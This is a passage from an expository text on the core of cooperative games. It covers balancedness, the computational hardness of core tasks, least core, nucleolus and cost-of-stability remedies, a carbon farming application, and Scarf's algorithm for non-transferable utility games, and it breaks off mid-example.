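When players share a cost, a core allocation exists exactly when using coalitions fractionally cannot lower the total cost. Suppose five committees sit in a ring and each shares a member with the committee on either side, so neighbours cannot meet at the same time. Each session costs 1, and the five committees need three sessions. Two committees that are not neighbours could share one session, so they will pay at most 1 between them. There are five such pairs and each committee belongs to two, so the five committees will pay at most 2.5 in total. This does not cover the cost of 3, so no core allocation exists.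 Fractions do lower the cost here, since a half-length session for each of the five pairs would cost 2.5 in total.

*Matroid Packing Games* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a quick test for games in which a coalition earns 1 for every complete team it can assemble. The possible teams must form a matroid, which roughly means that all teams have the same size and that anyone who leaves a team can be replaced by someone from any team that does not include them. For example, the players might own links between three sites, and a team is any two links that together connect all three.

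The test starts by forming as many separate teams as possible. A core allocation gives nothing to the players left over. If player j could take player i's place in a team, then j must receive at least as much as i, or the rest of the team would gain by swapping them. So any player whom a leftover player could replace also gets nothing, as does anyone whom that player could replace, and so on. The core is nonempty exactly when at least one player can't be reached by any chain of replacements that starts with a leftover player.

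With one link between each pair of sites, any two links make a team and the third is left over. The third link could replace either of the others, so a core allocation would have to give every link 0, and the core is empty. Adding a second link between two of the sites allows two teams with no link left over, and paying each link 1/2 is then a core allocation. The rule also explains the glove market result, since a spare left glove could replace any other left glove.

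### Three tasks of different difficulty

One may want to test whether a particular allocation is in the core, decide whether the core is empty, or find a core allocation. Computer scientists usually call a task easy if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the game's description. Many other tasks are NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield polynomial-time methods for a huge range of well-known problems for which no one has found such a method. Most researchers doubt that one exists.

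Flow games show that the three tasks can differ in difficulty. Each player owns a one-way pipe in a network, and a coalition earns the largest flow it can send from a source to a destination through its own pipes. A cut is a set of pipes that every route from the source to the destination must cross. A core allocation can be found by choosing a cut with the smallest total capacity and paying the owner of each pipe in it that pipe's capacity. These payments add up to v(N) because the largest possible flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. Each coalition receives at least what it could earn because anything it sends must cross the cut through its own pipes.

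A flow game therefore always has a core allocation that is easy to find. But checking whether an arbitrary allocation is in the core is NP-hard when pipes can have different capacities. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) credits this result to Fang and co-authors. The table compares this case with some others.

| Game | Test an allocation | Decide whether the core is empty | Find a core allocation |
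|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Easy | Never empty | Easy |
| Matching on any graph | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Matroid packing | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Flow, every capacity 1 | Easy | Never empty | Easy |
| Flow, any capacities | Hard | Never empty | Easy |
| Committees sharing sessions | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The last row covers committees with any pattern of shared members. Deng and colleagues call this the minimum colouring game, because it amounts to colouring a map so that neighbouring regions have different colours.

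A flow game can have an empty core when some pipes are public and any coalition may use them. Suppose all traffic passes through one public pipe and then through either of two private pipes, and each pipe has capacity 1. Each private owner can earn 1 alone, but the two together also earn only 1, so no division gives both owners what they could earn alone. The public pipe is the only smallest cut, and it has no owner to receive the payoff. If a second public pipe of capacity 1 ran alongside the first, the total flow would be 2, the private pipes would also form a smallest cut, and each owner could receive 1.

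Reijnierse and co-authors proved that, when every capacity is 1, the core is nonempty exactly when some smallest cut contains no public pipe. Lu and colleagues extend the efficient methods to games with an empty core by finding the allocations that minimize the largest shortfall of any coalition. They replace the conditions for coalitions with conditions for flows, and a standard minimum-cost flow calculation then finds a violated condition if there is one.

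### Incomes from a road network

Even a game with a short description can be hard to check. In the games that Deng and Papadimitriou study, the players are points in a graph and every line between two points has a weight. A coalition's value is the total weight of the lines between its members. For example, the players might be cities, and each weight might be the net income from the road between two of them, which is negative if the road costs more to maintain than it earns.

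One way to share the total is to split each road's income equally between the two cities it connects. This is also the Shapley value, because when cities join in a random order, each of the two is equally likely to arrive second and add the road's income. A coalition S then receives v(S) plus half the income from the roads that lead out of S. The equal split is in the core if no coalition's outgoing roads have a negative total income.

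Now suppose the roads out of some coalition S have a negative total. S and the remaining cities would avoid that loss by separating, and their combined earnings would exceed v(N), so the core is empty. For example, let the road between cities 1 and 2 earn 60, the road between 1 and 3 earn 50, and the road between 2 and 3 lose 70. The three cities together earn 40, but cities 1 and 3 can earn 50 by leaving city 2 out.

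So the equal split is in the core whenever any allocation is, and the core is empty only if some division into two groups earns more than the grand coalition. Such a division is the simplest kind of balanced collection, yet finding one is NP-hard. With 50 cities, 1,225 road incomes describe the whole game, but there are more than 500 trillion ways to divide the cities into two groups. Deng and Papadimitriou prove NP-hardness by starting from the well-known hard problem of dividing a graph's points into two groups so that the lines between them have a large total weight. They make the weights negative, so that a heavy cut makes a loss, and add two points to set how heavy the cut must be. The equal split is therefore the best candidate for a core allocation and is quick to compute, but no known method can always tell quickly whether it is in the core.

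The difficulty disappears if no road loses money. The roads leaving a coalition then cannot have a negative total, so the equal split is always in the core. The game is also convex, because a new city adds the income from its roads to the cities already present, which cannot fall as more cities join. Other allocations are also easy to test, because an allocation is in the core exactly when the two cities on each road can divide its income, with neither share negative, so that every city's shares add up to its payoff.

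The three-firm game at c = 150 has this form, because the grand coalition earns exactly the sum of the pair values. The equal split is (55, 50, 45). The allocation (70, 50, 30) is also in the core:

| Income to divide | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 from firms 1 and 2 | 40 | 20 | |
| 50 from firms 1 and 3 | 30 | | 20 |
| 40 from firms 2 and 3 | | 30 | 10 |
| Payoff | 70 | 50 | 30 |

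Under such a division, a coalition's members receive all the income it could earn by itself, so it has no reason to leave. Fast methods can find the division by treating it as a problem of sending money through a network from the pairs to the players. If some of the money cannot get through, the bottleneck can be used to identify a coalition that receives less than its value.

Deng and Papadimitriou argue that computational difficulty should count against a solution concept, because real people and firms have limited capacity for reasoning. The same limits, however, may allow an allocation outside the core to last, if the coalitions that would gain by leaving are too hard to find. An NP-hardness result also concerns the worst cases, and many particular games of the same kind may be easy.

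### Adding constraints only when they matter

In practice, analysts use constraint generation to avoid writing out the conditions for most coalitions. They begin with a few of the core's conditions and find an allocation that meets them. They then look for the coalition with the largest shortfall, add its condition and solve again. If no coalition has a shortfall, the allocation is in the core. If no allocation meets the conditions collected so far, the core is empty.

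Take the three firms at c = 80, and start by requiring only that nobody receives less than 0. The method might proceed as follows:

| Allocation | Largest shortfall | Condition to add |
|---|---|---|
| (80, 0, 0) | Firms 2 and 3 have 0 and can earn 40 | x2 + x3 ≥ 40 |
| (40, 40, 0) | Firms 1 and 3 have 40 and can earn 50 | x1 + x3 ≥ 50 |
| (40, 30, 10) | None | |

The last allocation is in the core, and finding it did not require adding the condition for firms 1 and 2 to the program. At c = 72, the same steps lead to (32, 22, 18), which gives firms 1 and 2 a total of 54 when they can earn 60 together. Once their condition is added, the three conditions require a total of at least 75, so no division of the 72 can meet them all and the core is empty.

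Constraint generation depends on finding the worst shortfall without trying every coalition. This is a separate optimisation problem of choosing a coalition and its plan of action together to maximise what its members would earn minus what they now receive. If that problem can be solved in polynomial time, so can the problem of finding a core allocation or showing that none exists. In the road network with loss-making roads, the search for the worst shortfall is NP-hard, so constraint generation is not guaranteed to be fast, although it may still need only a few rounds.

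*Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın, 2026) credits Göthe-Lundgren and co-authors with using constraint generation in 1996 to share the costs of delivery routes. The games it studies resemble Owen's production games, except that projects are indivisible. Municipalities might pool their budgets to pay for a bridge, which must be funded in full or not at all. Owen's resource prices then no longer guarantee a core allocation. If there is one project to fund and any two of three municipalities can afford it, the game is the majority game, which has an empty core.

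Calculating even one coalition's value in these games can be NP-hard. Lee and colleagues also let the players split into several groups, and require that no part of any group could gain by leaving it. Their method looks for the stable arrangement with the highest total payoff. In tests where players pooled their budgets to choose among indivisible items, it found that arrangement and proved it optimal for up to 16 players. With 30 players, it came within 1 percent of the highest total that could still be possible, after calculating 766 of the roughly one billion coalition values.

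## Dividing the payoff when the core is empty

When the core is empty, a group that still wants to divide its earnings has to relax some part of the definition. Each remedy relaxes a different part, and two examples help to compare them. One is the three-firm game at c = 72, where the overlapping pairs require a total of 75. The other comes from *On the closest balanced game* and has four companies with these values:

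| Coalition size | Values |
|---|---|
| One company | v(1) = 32, v(2) = 25, v(3) = 27, v(4) = 16 |
| Two companies | v(12) = 46, v(13) = 46, v(14) = 38, v(23) = 49, v(24) = 26, v(34) = 54 |
| Three companies | v(123) = 95, v(124) = 79, v(134) = 64, v(234) = 88 |
| All four | v(N) = 100 |

The three firms lose at least 12 by breaking up. The four companies gain by splitting into company 1, which earns 32 alone, and the other three, which earn 88 together, for a total of 120.

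### Lowering every claim by the same amount

Shapley and Shubik proposed in 1966 that every coalition's claim could fall by a fixed amount ε. The ε-core is the set of allocations that satisfy

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than N.

One can think of ε as the amount a coalition would lose by breaking away, for example in legal fees and lost time. A coalition facing that loss would gain nothing by rejecting an allocation in the ε-core. The ε-core is always nonempty when ε is large enough. The least core is the ε-core for the smallest ε that makes it nonempty, and it contains the allocations that minimize the largest shortfall, v(S) − x(S).

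For the three firms, adding the reduced claims of the pairs gives 2 × 72 ≥ 150 − 3ε, so ε is at least 2. At ε = 2, the pairs must receive exactly 58, 48 and 38, so the only possible allocation is (34, 24, 14).

For the four companies, the claims of company 1 and of the other three must together fall by 20, so ε is at least 10. At ε = 10, company 1 receives 22 and the others share 78. The reduced claims of the remaining coalitions limit companies 2, 3 and 4 to 34, 31 and 15. These limits add up to 80, which is 2 more than the 78 they share, so the least core is a triangle with corners (22, 34, 31, 13), (22, 34, 29, 15) and (22, 32, 31, 15).

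Both values of ε follow from balancing weights. With weights of 1/2, the three pairs earn 3 more than the 72 available, and the weights add up to 3/2, so ε is 3 ÷ (3/2) = 2. The collection {1, 234} earns 20 too much with a total weight of 2, so ε is 20 ÷ 2 = 10. By linear programming duality, the least core's ε is always the largest ratio of excess to total weight over the balanced collections that leave out N.

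If the core is nonempty, ε can be negative. The least core then contains the core allocations that maximize the smallest surplus any coalition receives over what it could earn alone. For the three firms at c = 100, it is about (43.3, 33.3, 23.3), which pays each pair 16.7 more than it could earn alone.

An equal cut takes a larger share from small coalitions. Company 1 gives up 10 of its 32, while the other three companies together give up 10 of their 88. Large coalitions can also determine the result. When 101 taxi passengers share the fare equally, the 100 passengers who could fill fifty taxis by leaving one person behind have the largest shortfall, about £2.48, though each would gain only about 2.5p.

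Cutting claims in proportion to a coalition's size avoids this. For the four companies, the cut is 5 per member, so company 1 gets 27 and the other three together get 73. One can also cut every claim by the same percentage, as *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (2015) does with the "multiplicative" least core. The four companies' claims add up to 120, but only 100 is available, so each coalition receives at least five-sixths of its value, and company 1 gets 26.7. The three firms get 33.6, 24 and 14.4, so each pair receives 96 percent of what it could earn.

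### The nucleolus

The least core minimizes only the largest shortfall. David Schmeidler's nucleolus, introduced in 1969, is the allocation that makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then, among the allocations that achieve this, makes the second-largest as small as possible, and so on through the shortfalls of all coalitions.

In the four-company game, every allocation in the triangle leaves company 1 and the trio 234 each with a shortfall of 10. The next largest shortfalls are those of 34, 123 and 124. The largest of these three is smallest at the centre of the triangle, (22, 33.3, 30.3, 14.3), where all three equal about 9.3.

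This procedure always ends with one allocation. Suppose two different allocations tied for the best list. Each coalition's shortfall under their average would be the average of its shortfalls under the two allocations. Averaging lowers some of the large shortfalls without raising any others above them, so the average would have a better list than either.

If the core is nonempty, it contains the nucleolus, because a core allocation leaves no coalition with a positive shortfall and the nucleolus minimizes the largest shortfall.

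Game theorists commonly choose the nucleolus only from individually rational allocations, as Aumann and Dreze (1974) do in *Cooperative games with coalition structures*. This restriction matters when players can earn a lot alone. The four companies earn 32 + 25 + 27 + 16 = 100 separately, which is exactly v(N), so the only individually rational allocation is (32, 25, 27, 16). It gives companies 2, 3 and 4 a total of 68, which is 20 less than they could earn together. The version without this restriction is called the prenucleolus. Here it reduces the trio's shortfall to 10, but company 1 receives 10 less than it would earn alone.

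### Paying the group to stay together

An outsider who wants the players to cooperate could add money to the total instead of asking coalitions to accept less. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest payment that makes the core nonempty when added to v(N). The players receive it only if they all stay together, because a coalition that could leave with its share would still have a reason to go.

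The three firms need a subsidy of 3, which raises the total to 75 and produces the allocation (35, 25, 15). The four companies need a subsidy of 20, because no smaller amount can satisfy both company 1 and the other three. With that subsidy, the allocation (32, 30, 38, 20) gives every coalition at least its value.

The case for paying is much stronger in the three-firm game, where three units of outside money preserve a partnership whose break-up would reduce the total payoff by at least 12. In the other game, the outsider would pay 20 to keep together four companies that could earn the same 20 by separating. Paying then makes sense only if the outsider has some other reason to want a single group, such as a common technical standard.

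The subsidy can be large compared with what the players earn. Suppose n voters divide a prize of 1 and any q of them can win it. Giving each voter 1/q satisfies every winning coalition, for a total of n/q. No smaller total is enough. If the voters sit in a circle, each of the n coalitions of q consecutive voters must receive at least 1, and each voter belongs to q of these coalitions, so the total is at least n/q. The subsidy is therefore n/q − 1, which is 0.5 in the three-player majority game and about 0.96 for 100 voters who need 51 votes.

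Bachrach and colleagues prove that a superadditive game with n players never needs a subsidy of more than (√n − 1) × v(N), and that some large games come close to this bound. A seven-player game suggests why the subsidy can be so large. Let a coalition win 1 if it contains any of the teams 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356, and 0 otherwise. Any two teams share a member, so two disjoint coalitions can't both win, and the game is superadditive. Each player belongs to three teams, so giving each team a weight of 1/3 shows that the players need 7/3 in total. The subsidy is therefore 4/3, which is more than v(N) = 1.

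Finding the exact subsidy can also be difficult. Bachrach and colleagues show that the problem is coNP-hard, a notion closely related to NP-hardness, in voting games where players have different numbers of votes. They also give a fast method that approximates the subsidy as closely as desired.

The cost of stability and the least core are closely related. When the core is empty, the subsidy is always larger than ε but never more than n times as large. The percentage version of the least core is even more closely related to the cost of stability. Scaling the subsidised payoffs (35, 25, 15) down until they add up to 72 gives (33.6, 24, 14.4), the allocation found above.

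### Letting the group split up

It would be cheaper for the four companies to stop working as one group. Aumann and Dreze extend the core to any partition of the players, which they call a coalition structure. Each group divides exactly its own value, with no payments between groups. The stability test still covers every coalition, including those with members from different groups.

If company 1 works alone and the others work together, company 1 receives 32 and companies 2, 3 and 4 share 88. The allocation (32, 30, 38, 20) passes the test without a subsidy. Other allocations also pass, and company 2, for example, can receive anything from 25 to 34.

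Stability inside each group, the weaker test that Lee and colleagues use, protects a group from splitting but does not prevent members of different groups from joining forces. Suppose companies 2, 3 and 4 instead receive 25, 27 and 36. No part of the trio could do better by leaving to work separately, but companies 1, 2 and 3 now have 84 between them and could earn 95 as a new group.

Aumann and Dreze illustrate the effect of outsiders with a vote. Players 1, 2 and 3 have one vote each, player 4 has two, and three votes win a prize of 1. Players 2, 3 and 4 have formed a group without player 1. If player 1 did not exist, player 4 would have a veto, and the nucleolus would give player 4 the whole prize. But players 2 and 3 can win with player 1's help, so the nucleolus gives them 1/4 each and player 4 only 1/2.

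When the core is empty, splitting into separate groups can make a stable division possible only if the groups would earn more in total than the grand coalition. Airiau, in *Cooperative Games Lecture 4*, defines a game's superadditive cover by replacing each coalition's value with the most its members could earn, whether together or in separate groups. Aumann and Dreze prove that if a partition has any stable divisions, they are exactly the core of this cover. The three-firm game at c = 72 is its own cover and its core is empty, so no partition of the firms has a stable division.

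### Reducing claims by different amounts

Some coalitions cause the conflict and others do not, so there is little reason to reduce all their claims equally. *On the closest balanced game* keeps v(N) fixed and looks for a balanced game w that makes

the sum of (v(S) − w(S))² over all coalitions S

as small as possible. There is always exactly one such game. Its core provides the proposed divisions, which the paper calls the least square core. The analyst can also give each squared term a weight, to protect the claims of coalitions that seem more important.

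For the four companies, the closest balanced game changes seven of the fourteen claims:

| Coalition | Original value | Reduced value | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 22.26 | 9.74 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.21 | 0.79 |
| 14 | 38 | 37.47 | 0.53 |
| 34 | 54 | 45.10 | 8.90 |
| 123 | 95 | 84.79 | 10.21 |
| 124 | 79 | 70.10 | 8.90 |
| 234 | 88 | 77.74 | 10.26 |

Its only core allocation is (22.26, 32.64, 29.89, 15.21), which gives each coalition with a reduced value exactly that value. This holds in general, because reducing a value further than necessary would only increase the sum of squares. One can therefore skip the search for a new game and look directly for the allocation with the smallest sum of squared shortfalls.

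For each company, the cuts to the coalitions that contain it add up to about 29.4. If the total were higher for one company than for another, moving a little money to that company would reduce the sum of squares. Dividing the cuts by 29.4 therefore gives balancing weights for the seven coalitions.

A method called CLOBIS finds the allocation in rounds. It begins by minimising the squared gaps between payoffs and values for every coalition, including those that receive too much. It then keeps only the coalitions that receive no more than their values and solves again, until the list stops changing. For the three firms at c = 72, the rounds are:

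| Allocation | Coalitions that receive no more than their values |
|---|---|
| (29, 24, 19) | 12, 13 |
| (38, 22, 12) | 12, 13, 23 |
| (34, 24, 14) | 12, 13, 23 |

The last two rounds produce the same list, so the method stops at (34, 24, 14). This allocation is also the least core, because the three pairs have symmetric roles in the conflict and each pair's claim falls by 2.

In tests with random games, CLOBIS needed about four rounds on average and took 14 seconds for 20 players, while a standard optimisation method took about three minutes for 12. CLOBIS can occasionally get stuck in a loop, but restarting it from a different list of coalitions usually solves the problem.

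### How often a single allocation remains

A method that produces one allocation is easier to use than one that produces a set the players must still choose from. The paper tests how often the closest balanced game has just one core allocation by setting v(N) = 0 and drawing the other coalition values independently at random between −10 and 10. Each figure comes from 5,000 games.

| Players | Share with a single core allocation |
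|---|---|
| 3 | 66.9% |
| 4 | 94.1% |
| 5 | 99.9% |
| 6 | 100.0% |
| 7 | 100.0% |

Some games in these samples were balanced from the start. In a separate run with 20,000 three-player games, about a tenth were already balanced, and roughly three quarters of the rest ended with a single core allocation.

The closest balanced game lies on the boundary of the cone of balanced games, where the weighted values of the coalitions in at least one minimal balanced collection sum to exactly v(N). Every coalition in that collection must then receive exactly its value. Garcia-Segador and colleagues proved that if the collection contains n coalitions, these equations determine all n payoffs. With fewer coalitions, the payoffs can usually vary. Suppose coalitions 34, 123 and 124 were each worth 15 less in the four-company game. Then only the values of company 1 and the trio 234 would need to be cut, by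 10 each, and the trio could divide its 78 in many ways.

As n grows, collections with fewer than n coalitions become negligible, so almost every facet of the cone produces a single core allocation. The closest game often lies where several facets meet, but *On the closest balanced game* proves that almost all of these lower-dimensional faces also produce a single core allocation.

Faces that make up a large share of the total can still have a small combined probability, because a random game may be much more likely to fall on one of the rare exceptions. The theorem therefore needs a condition, which the paper calls "No Excessive Face Probability Concentration". Under this condition, the ratio of the most likely face's probability to the average face's probability must stay below 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n². The share of exceptional faces shrinks roughly like 2^(−n²),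 so their total probability still approaches 0, and the probability of a single core allocation approaches 1.

The simulations are consistent with this result but do not prove that the condition holds for the games they sample. Games from real applications also differ from random ones because their values usually depend on shared costs, resources or skills. The result gives good reason to expect a single allocation in an irregular game with many players, but does not guarantee one for any particular kind of game.

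### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Three firms at c = 72 | Four companies |
|---|---|---|
| Least core | (34, 24, 14) | Company 1 gets 22, the others share 78 |
| Nucleolus | (34, 24, 14) | (32, 25, 27, 16) |
| Prenucleolus | (34, 24, 14) | (22, 33.3, 30.3, 14.3) |
| Subsidy | 3, giving (35, 25, 15) | 20, giving (32, 30, 38, 20) or others |
| Splitting up | No stable division | (32, 30, 38, 20) or others |
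| Least square core | (34, 24, 14) | (22.3, 32.6, 29.9, 15.2) |

Reducing coalitions' claims requires no outside money, but some coalitions still have a reason to leave. They will stay only if leaving would lower their payoff or if the players accept the rule as a fair compromise. A subsidy removes the reason to leave completely, but an outsider has to pay for it. Splitting into separate coalitions also removes it without a subsidy, provided that some partition of the players earns enough to meet every coalition's claim.

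The nucleolus and prenucleolus always select a single allocation. The other methods can allow several, although the least square core rarely does in large random games. The methods also divide the losses differently between small and large coalitions. Company 1, for example, loses 10 in the least core, 9.74 in the least square core, 5.33 with equal percentage cuts and 5 with equal cuts per head.

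A group that has no need to stay together should first consider splitting up. The four-company example assumes that cooperation among all four would benefit everyone, but its values contradict this. The companies earn as much by working alone as they do together, and 20 more if companies 2, 3 and 4 form a group. Separation can give them (32, 33, 35, 20), which is stable and pays every company more than the least square core does. Asking company 1 to accept 22.26 to keep a partnership that makes the group poorer would be a mistake. The least square core is more suitable for the three firms, which would lose by separating, or for companies that a law or contract requires to work together.

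### Sharing the income from carbon farming

These methods are also useful when the core contains many allocations. *A Cooperative Game Theoretic Model for Sustainable, Smallholder Carbon Farming* (Charan, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) studies small farms that could sell carbon credits. Certification has fixed costs of $3,000, so none of the farmers in the main simulations could afford to certify alone. When 15 farmers certified together, they gained an average of $5,929 in total. Of this, $1,358 was shared carbon income, and the rest came from better yields and lower costs on each farmer's own land.

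The core was nonempty in all ten simulated groups. On average, the least core gave every smaller coalition at least $74.60 more than it could get by leaving. This margin was large because most smaller coalitions could not cover the cost of certification. Even simple rules, such as dividing the carbon income by land area, produced core allocations.

The choice of rule still affected how much individual farmers gained. In one group, the smallest farm gained $61.50 under both the least core and the nucleolus, but the largest gained $1,045 under the least core and $1,276 under the nucleolus. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount, was 0.31 for the least core and 0.41 for the nucleolus. Charan and colleagues call the least core the most egalitarian of the core-based rules. That result depends partly on their choice of the least-core allocation with the smallest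 sum of squared shares, a criterion that favours equality. The nucleolus is also in the least core, so the least core as a whole does not favour small farms.

Simple rules became less reliable when carbon prices rose and some land stored much more carbon than other land. When the price was $300 a tonne, five times the main price, and each farm's carbon storage varied by up to 60 percent either way, dividing by area failed in all ten groups. On average, 524 coalitions could do better by leaving. The Shapley value reduced that average to 15, but it was in the core for only one of the ten groups. The coalitions with the most to gain usually contained 12 to 14 of the 15 farmers and left out one or two whose land stored little carbon.

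Charan and colleagues recommend public support for certification costs. This differs from a stabilising subsidy, which the farmers would lose if any of them left. A grant open to every group would make certification affordable for more farmers, but it would also help a majority form a group without its least productive neighbours. If the aim is to keep those neighbours in the scheme, the grant should depend on including them.

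## Games outside the basic model

The basic model assumes that players can pass money to one another, that there are finitely many players, and that a coalition's earnings do not depend on what outsiders do. Subsidies and reduced claims can hold a group together only if the first assumption is true. Dropping any of the three changes what we can prove from balancedness.

### Payoff that players cannot transfer

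Bludov and Musin describe a case in which two people work together but only one can receive the payment, and that person must pay a bank fee to transfer a share to the other. The total they keep depends on how they split the payment, so a single number cannot describe what the pair can achieve. Some payoffs, such as a shorter journey to work, cannot be transferred at all.

In a game without transferable utility, each coalition S has a set V(S) of payoff lists it can achieve for its members. If it can achieve one list, it can also achieve any list that gives them less. A payoff list is in the core if the grand coalition can achieve it and no coalition can give all its members strictly more.

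Suppose three consultants can work in pairs but cannot pay one another. Each gets a payoff of 2 from working with their favourite partner, 1 from working with the other and 0 from working alone. Consultant 1 prefers consultant 2, consultant 2 prefers consultant 3, and consultant 3 prefers consultant 1. If consultants 1 and 2 team up, the payoffs are (2, 1, 0), but consultants 2 and 3 would both do better together. The other two possible pairs can be broken up in the same way, so the core is empty if the three can at most form one pair and leave the third person out.

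The definition of balancedness also has to change, since there are no coalition values to add up. A game without transferable utility is balanced if, for every balanced collection, the grand coalition can achieve any payoff list x that every coalition in the collection can achieve for its own members. Each pair of consultants can give both its members at least 1, so balancedness applied to the collection {12, 13, 23} requires that the grand coalition can achieve (1, 1, 1). If a joint project for all three makes this possible, (1, 1, 1) is in the core, because every pair contains someone who would get only 1 from it and so has no reason to leave.

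When payoff is transferable, the new condition is equivalent to the old one. If every coalition in a balanced collection can achieve x, then x(N) is at most the weighted sum of their values, which the old condition limits to v(N). Conversely, if the weighted sum for a minimal balanced collection exceeds v(N), some payoff list gives each of its coalitions exactly its value. For the three firms at c = 72, this list is (35, 25, 15). Every pair can achieve it, but the grand coalition cannot because it adds up to 75.

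Herbert Scarf proved in *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967) that every balanced game without transferable utility has a nonempty core.

### Following a path to the core

Linear programming duality doesn't help here because the sets V(S) can have curved or jagged edges. Scarf instead gave a step-by-step procedure that cannot get stuck before reaching a solution. *Scarf's algorithm and stable marriages* (Faenza, He and Sethuraman, 2023) describes it as alternating between two lists of n coalitions each.

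The coalitions in the first list, the plan, can be weighted so that together they use up everyone's time, though some weights may be 0. The second list, the standard, sets each player's target at the lowest payoff the player would get from any coalition in the list. No coalition may beat all players' targets at once. So that each coalition can be compared with every player's target, the procedure also assigns it a dummy payoff for every outsider, higher than any real payoff.

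The two lists begin with all but one coalition in common. The procedure adds the missing coalition to the plan, which pushes another one out. It then removes that coalition from the standard too, and only one replacement keeps the standard valid. For the consultants, the steps are:

| Plan | Standard | Next to join the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 23 | 23 |
| 1, 3, 23 | 3, 13, 23 | 13 |
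| 1, 13, 23 | 12, 13, 23 | 12 |
| 12, 13, 23 | 12, 13, 23 | None |

The lists now agree. The plan gives each pair a weight of 1/2, and the standard sets a target of 1 for each player. Every player belongs to a coalition in the plan, so the targets are real payoffs, and no coalition can improve on them for all its members. Each pair in the plan can give both its members a payoff of 1. If the game is balanced, the grand coalition can therefore achieve (1, 1, 1), so this payoff list is in the core.

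Kintali (2008), in *Complexity of Scarf's Lemma and Related Problems*, gives a short argument that the procedure must end. Small changes to the numbers remove any ties, so every intermediate position has exactly two neighbours, while the starting position has only one. Returning to an earlier position would require an extra neighbour, so the path never repeats a position. Since there are finitely many positions, the path must stop at another position with a single neighbour, and the lists agree at every such position.

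If a coalition can achieve infinitely many payoff lists, the proof uses a finite sample of them and then takes a limit as the samples become finer. Only the last step requires the game to be balanced. Without that assumption, the procedure still finds payoffs that no coalition can improve on, but the players may need to divide their time among overlapping coalitions to achieve them. Bludov and Musin call the set of such payoff lists the fractional core, which is never empty. For the consultants, it contains (1, 1, 1) even if there is no joint project.

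Shapley's 1972 proof also follows a path, but through a triangle when there are three players. The proof labels each point of the triangle with a coalition that can go furthest from that point along a line on which all three payoffs rise equally. It then cuts the triangle into small pieces, and the corner labels of at least one piece contain a balanced collection. As the pieces shrink, they close in on a payoff list that every coalition in some balanced collection can just achieve and no coalition can improve on.

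Shapley applies the theorem to trade without money. Suppose the goods are divisible and each trader considers any average of two bundles at least as good as the worse of the two. Averaging bundles, as in market games, then shows that this game is also balanced, so a core allocation exists even when the traders have no common currency.

The path that Scarf's procedure follows can be very long. Kintali proved that the search problem behind Scarf's theorem is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems. The stable marriage problem is to match two groups who rank each other so that no two people prefer each other to their assigned partners. Faenza and colleagues showed that a suitable tie-breaking rule makes Scarf's procedure fast for this problem.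 They also found markets in which the procedure can reach only an exponentially small share of the stable matchings.

### Why balancedness is no longer necessary

A game without transferable utility can have a core allocation without being balanced. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core* (Predtetchinski and Herings, 2004) discusses an example by Louis Billera. Players 1 and 2 can divide 2 between them however they like. All three players together can give players 1 and 2 at most 1 each and player 3 at most 0. No other coalition can give anyone more than 0.

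The payoff list (1, 1, 0) is in the core, because players 1 and 2 cannot both get more than 1. But the game is not balanced, since balancedness requires the grand coalition to achieve every payoff list that all the coalitions in a balanced collection can achieve. The collection {12, 3} is balanced, and both its coalitions can achieve (2, 0, 0), which the grand coalition cannot. With transferable payoff, a grand coalition that could achieve (1, 1, 0) could also achieve (2, 0, 0) by moving 1 from player 2 to player 1. The core is nonempty even without such transfers, because it only has to contain one payoff list that the grand coalition can achieve and no coalition can improve on.

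A game that is not balanced can have a nonempty core even when the grand coalition can copy what separate groups do. Suppose the three consultants can together form any pair and leave the third person out, or carry out a joint project that pays (1, 2, 0). They still cannot achieve (1, 1, 1), so the game is not balanced. But (1, 2, 0) is in the core, because consultant 2 already has the highest possible payoff and consultant 1 would gain nothing by joining consultant 3.

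In 1970, Billera weakened the condition by letting the members of a coalition contribute time in unequal but fixed proportions. A game that is balanced for some choice of proportions has a nonempty core, but no fixed choice works for his three-player example. Predtetchinski and Herings let the proportions depend on the payoff list and proved that the core is nonempty if and only if the game is balanced for some such choice.

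In Billera's example, the coalition {1, 2} takes more time from whichever member gets less. At (2, 0, 0), it uses up player 2's time before player 1's. Player 1 must then spend the remaining time in a coalition that cannot give player 1 a payoff of 2, so (2, 0, 0) no longer violates the balancedness condition.

This closes the gap in the theory but is less useful as a test. To prove that a game with a nonempty core meets the condition, Predtetchinski and Herings construct the proportions from a core payoff list, and anyone who already has such a list does not need the test.

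### Public goods from pooled budgets

Owen's production games have a nonempty core because the players can share the revenue from what they make. In *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, Martínez Mori and Toriello (2026) study groups that produce public goods, whose benefits the members cannot trade. In their opening example, three bus riders each pay $1. A long line could serve all three, but riders 2 and 3 could use their $2 to run a short line more often. They will accept the long line only if it serves them well enough.

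Each player contributes resources and places a fixed value on a unit of each good. Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that the game is balanced, and so has a nonempty core, if no plan that some coalition could carry out would harm any player overall. This condition always holds when nobody places a negative value on any good.

The proof combines the plans of the coalitions in a balanced collection using the collection's weights, just as traders' bundles are combined in a market game, and the group can carry out the combined plan for the same reason. Each player receives at least the weighted average of what their own coalitions would provide, plus the benefits from the plans of coalitions they do not belong to. The condition ensures that these benefits are not negative.

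The core can be empty if somebody dislikes a good. Suppose three players have one unit of budget each, and each unit of budget buys one unit of either good:

| | Value of good 1 | Value of good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Player 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Player 3 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

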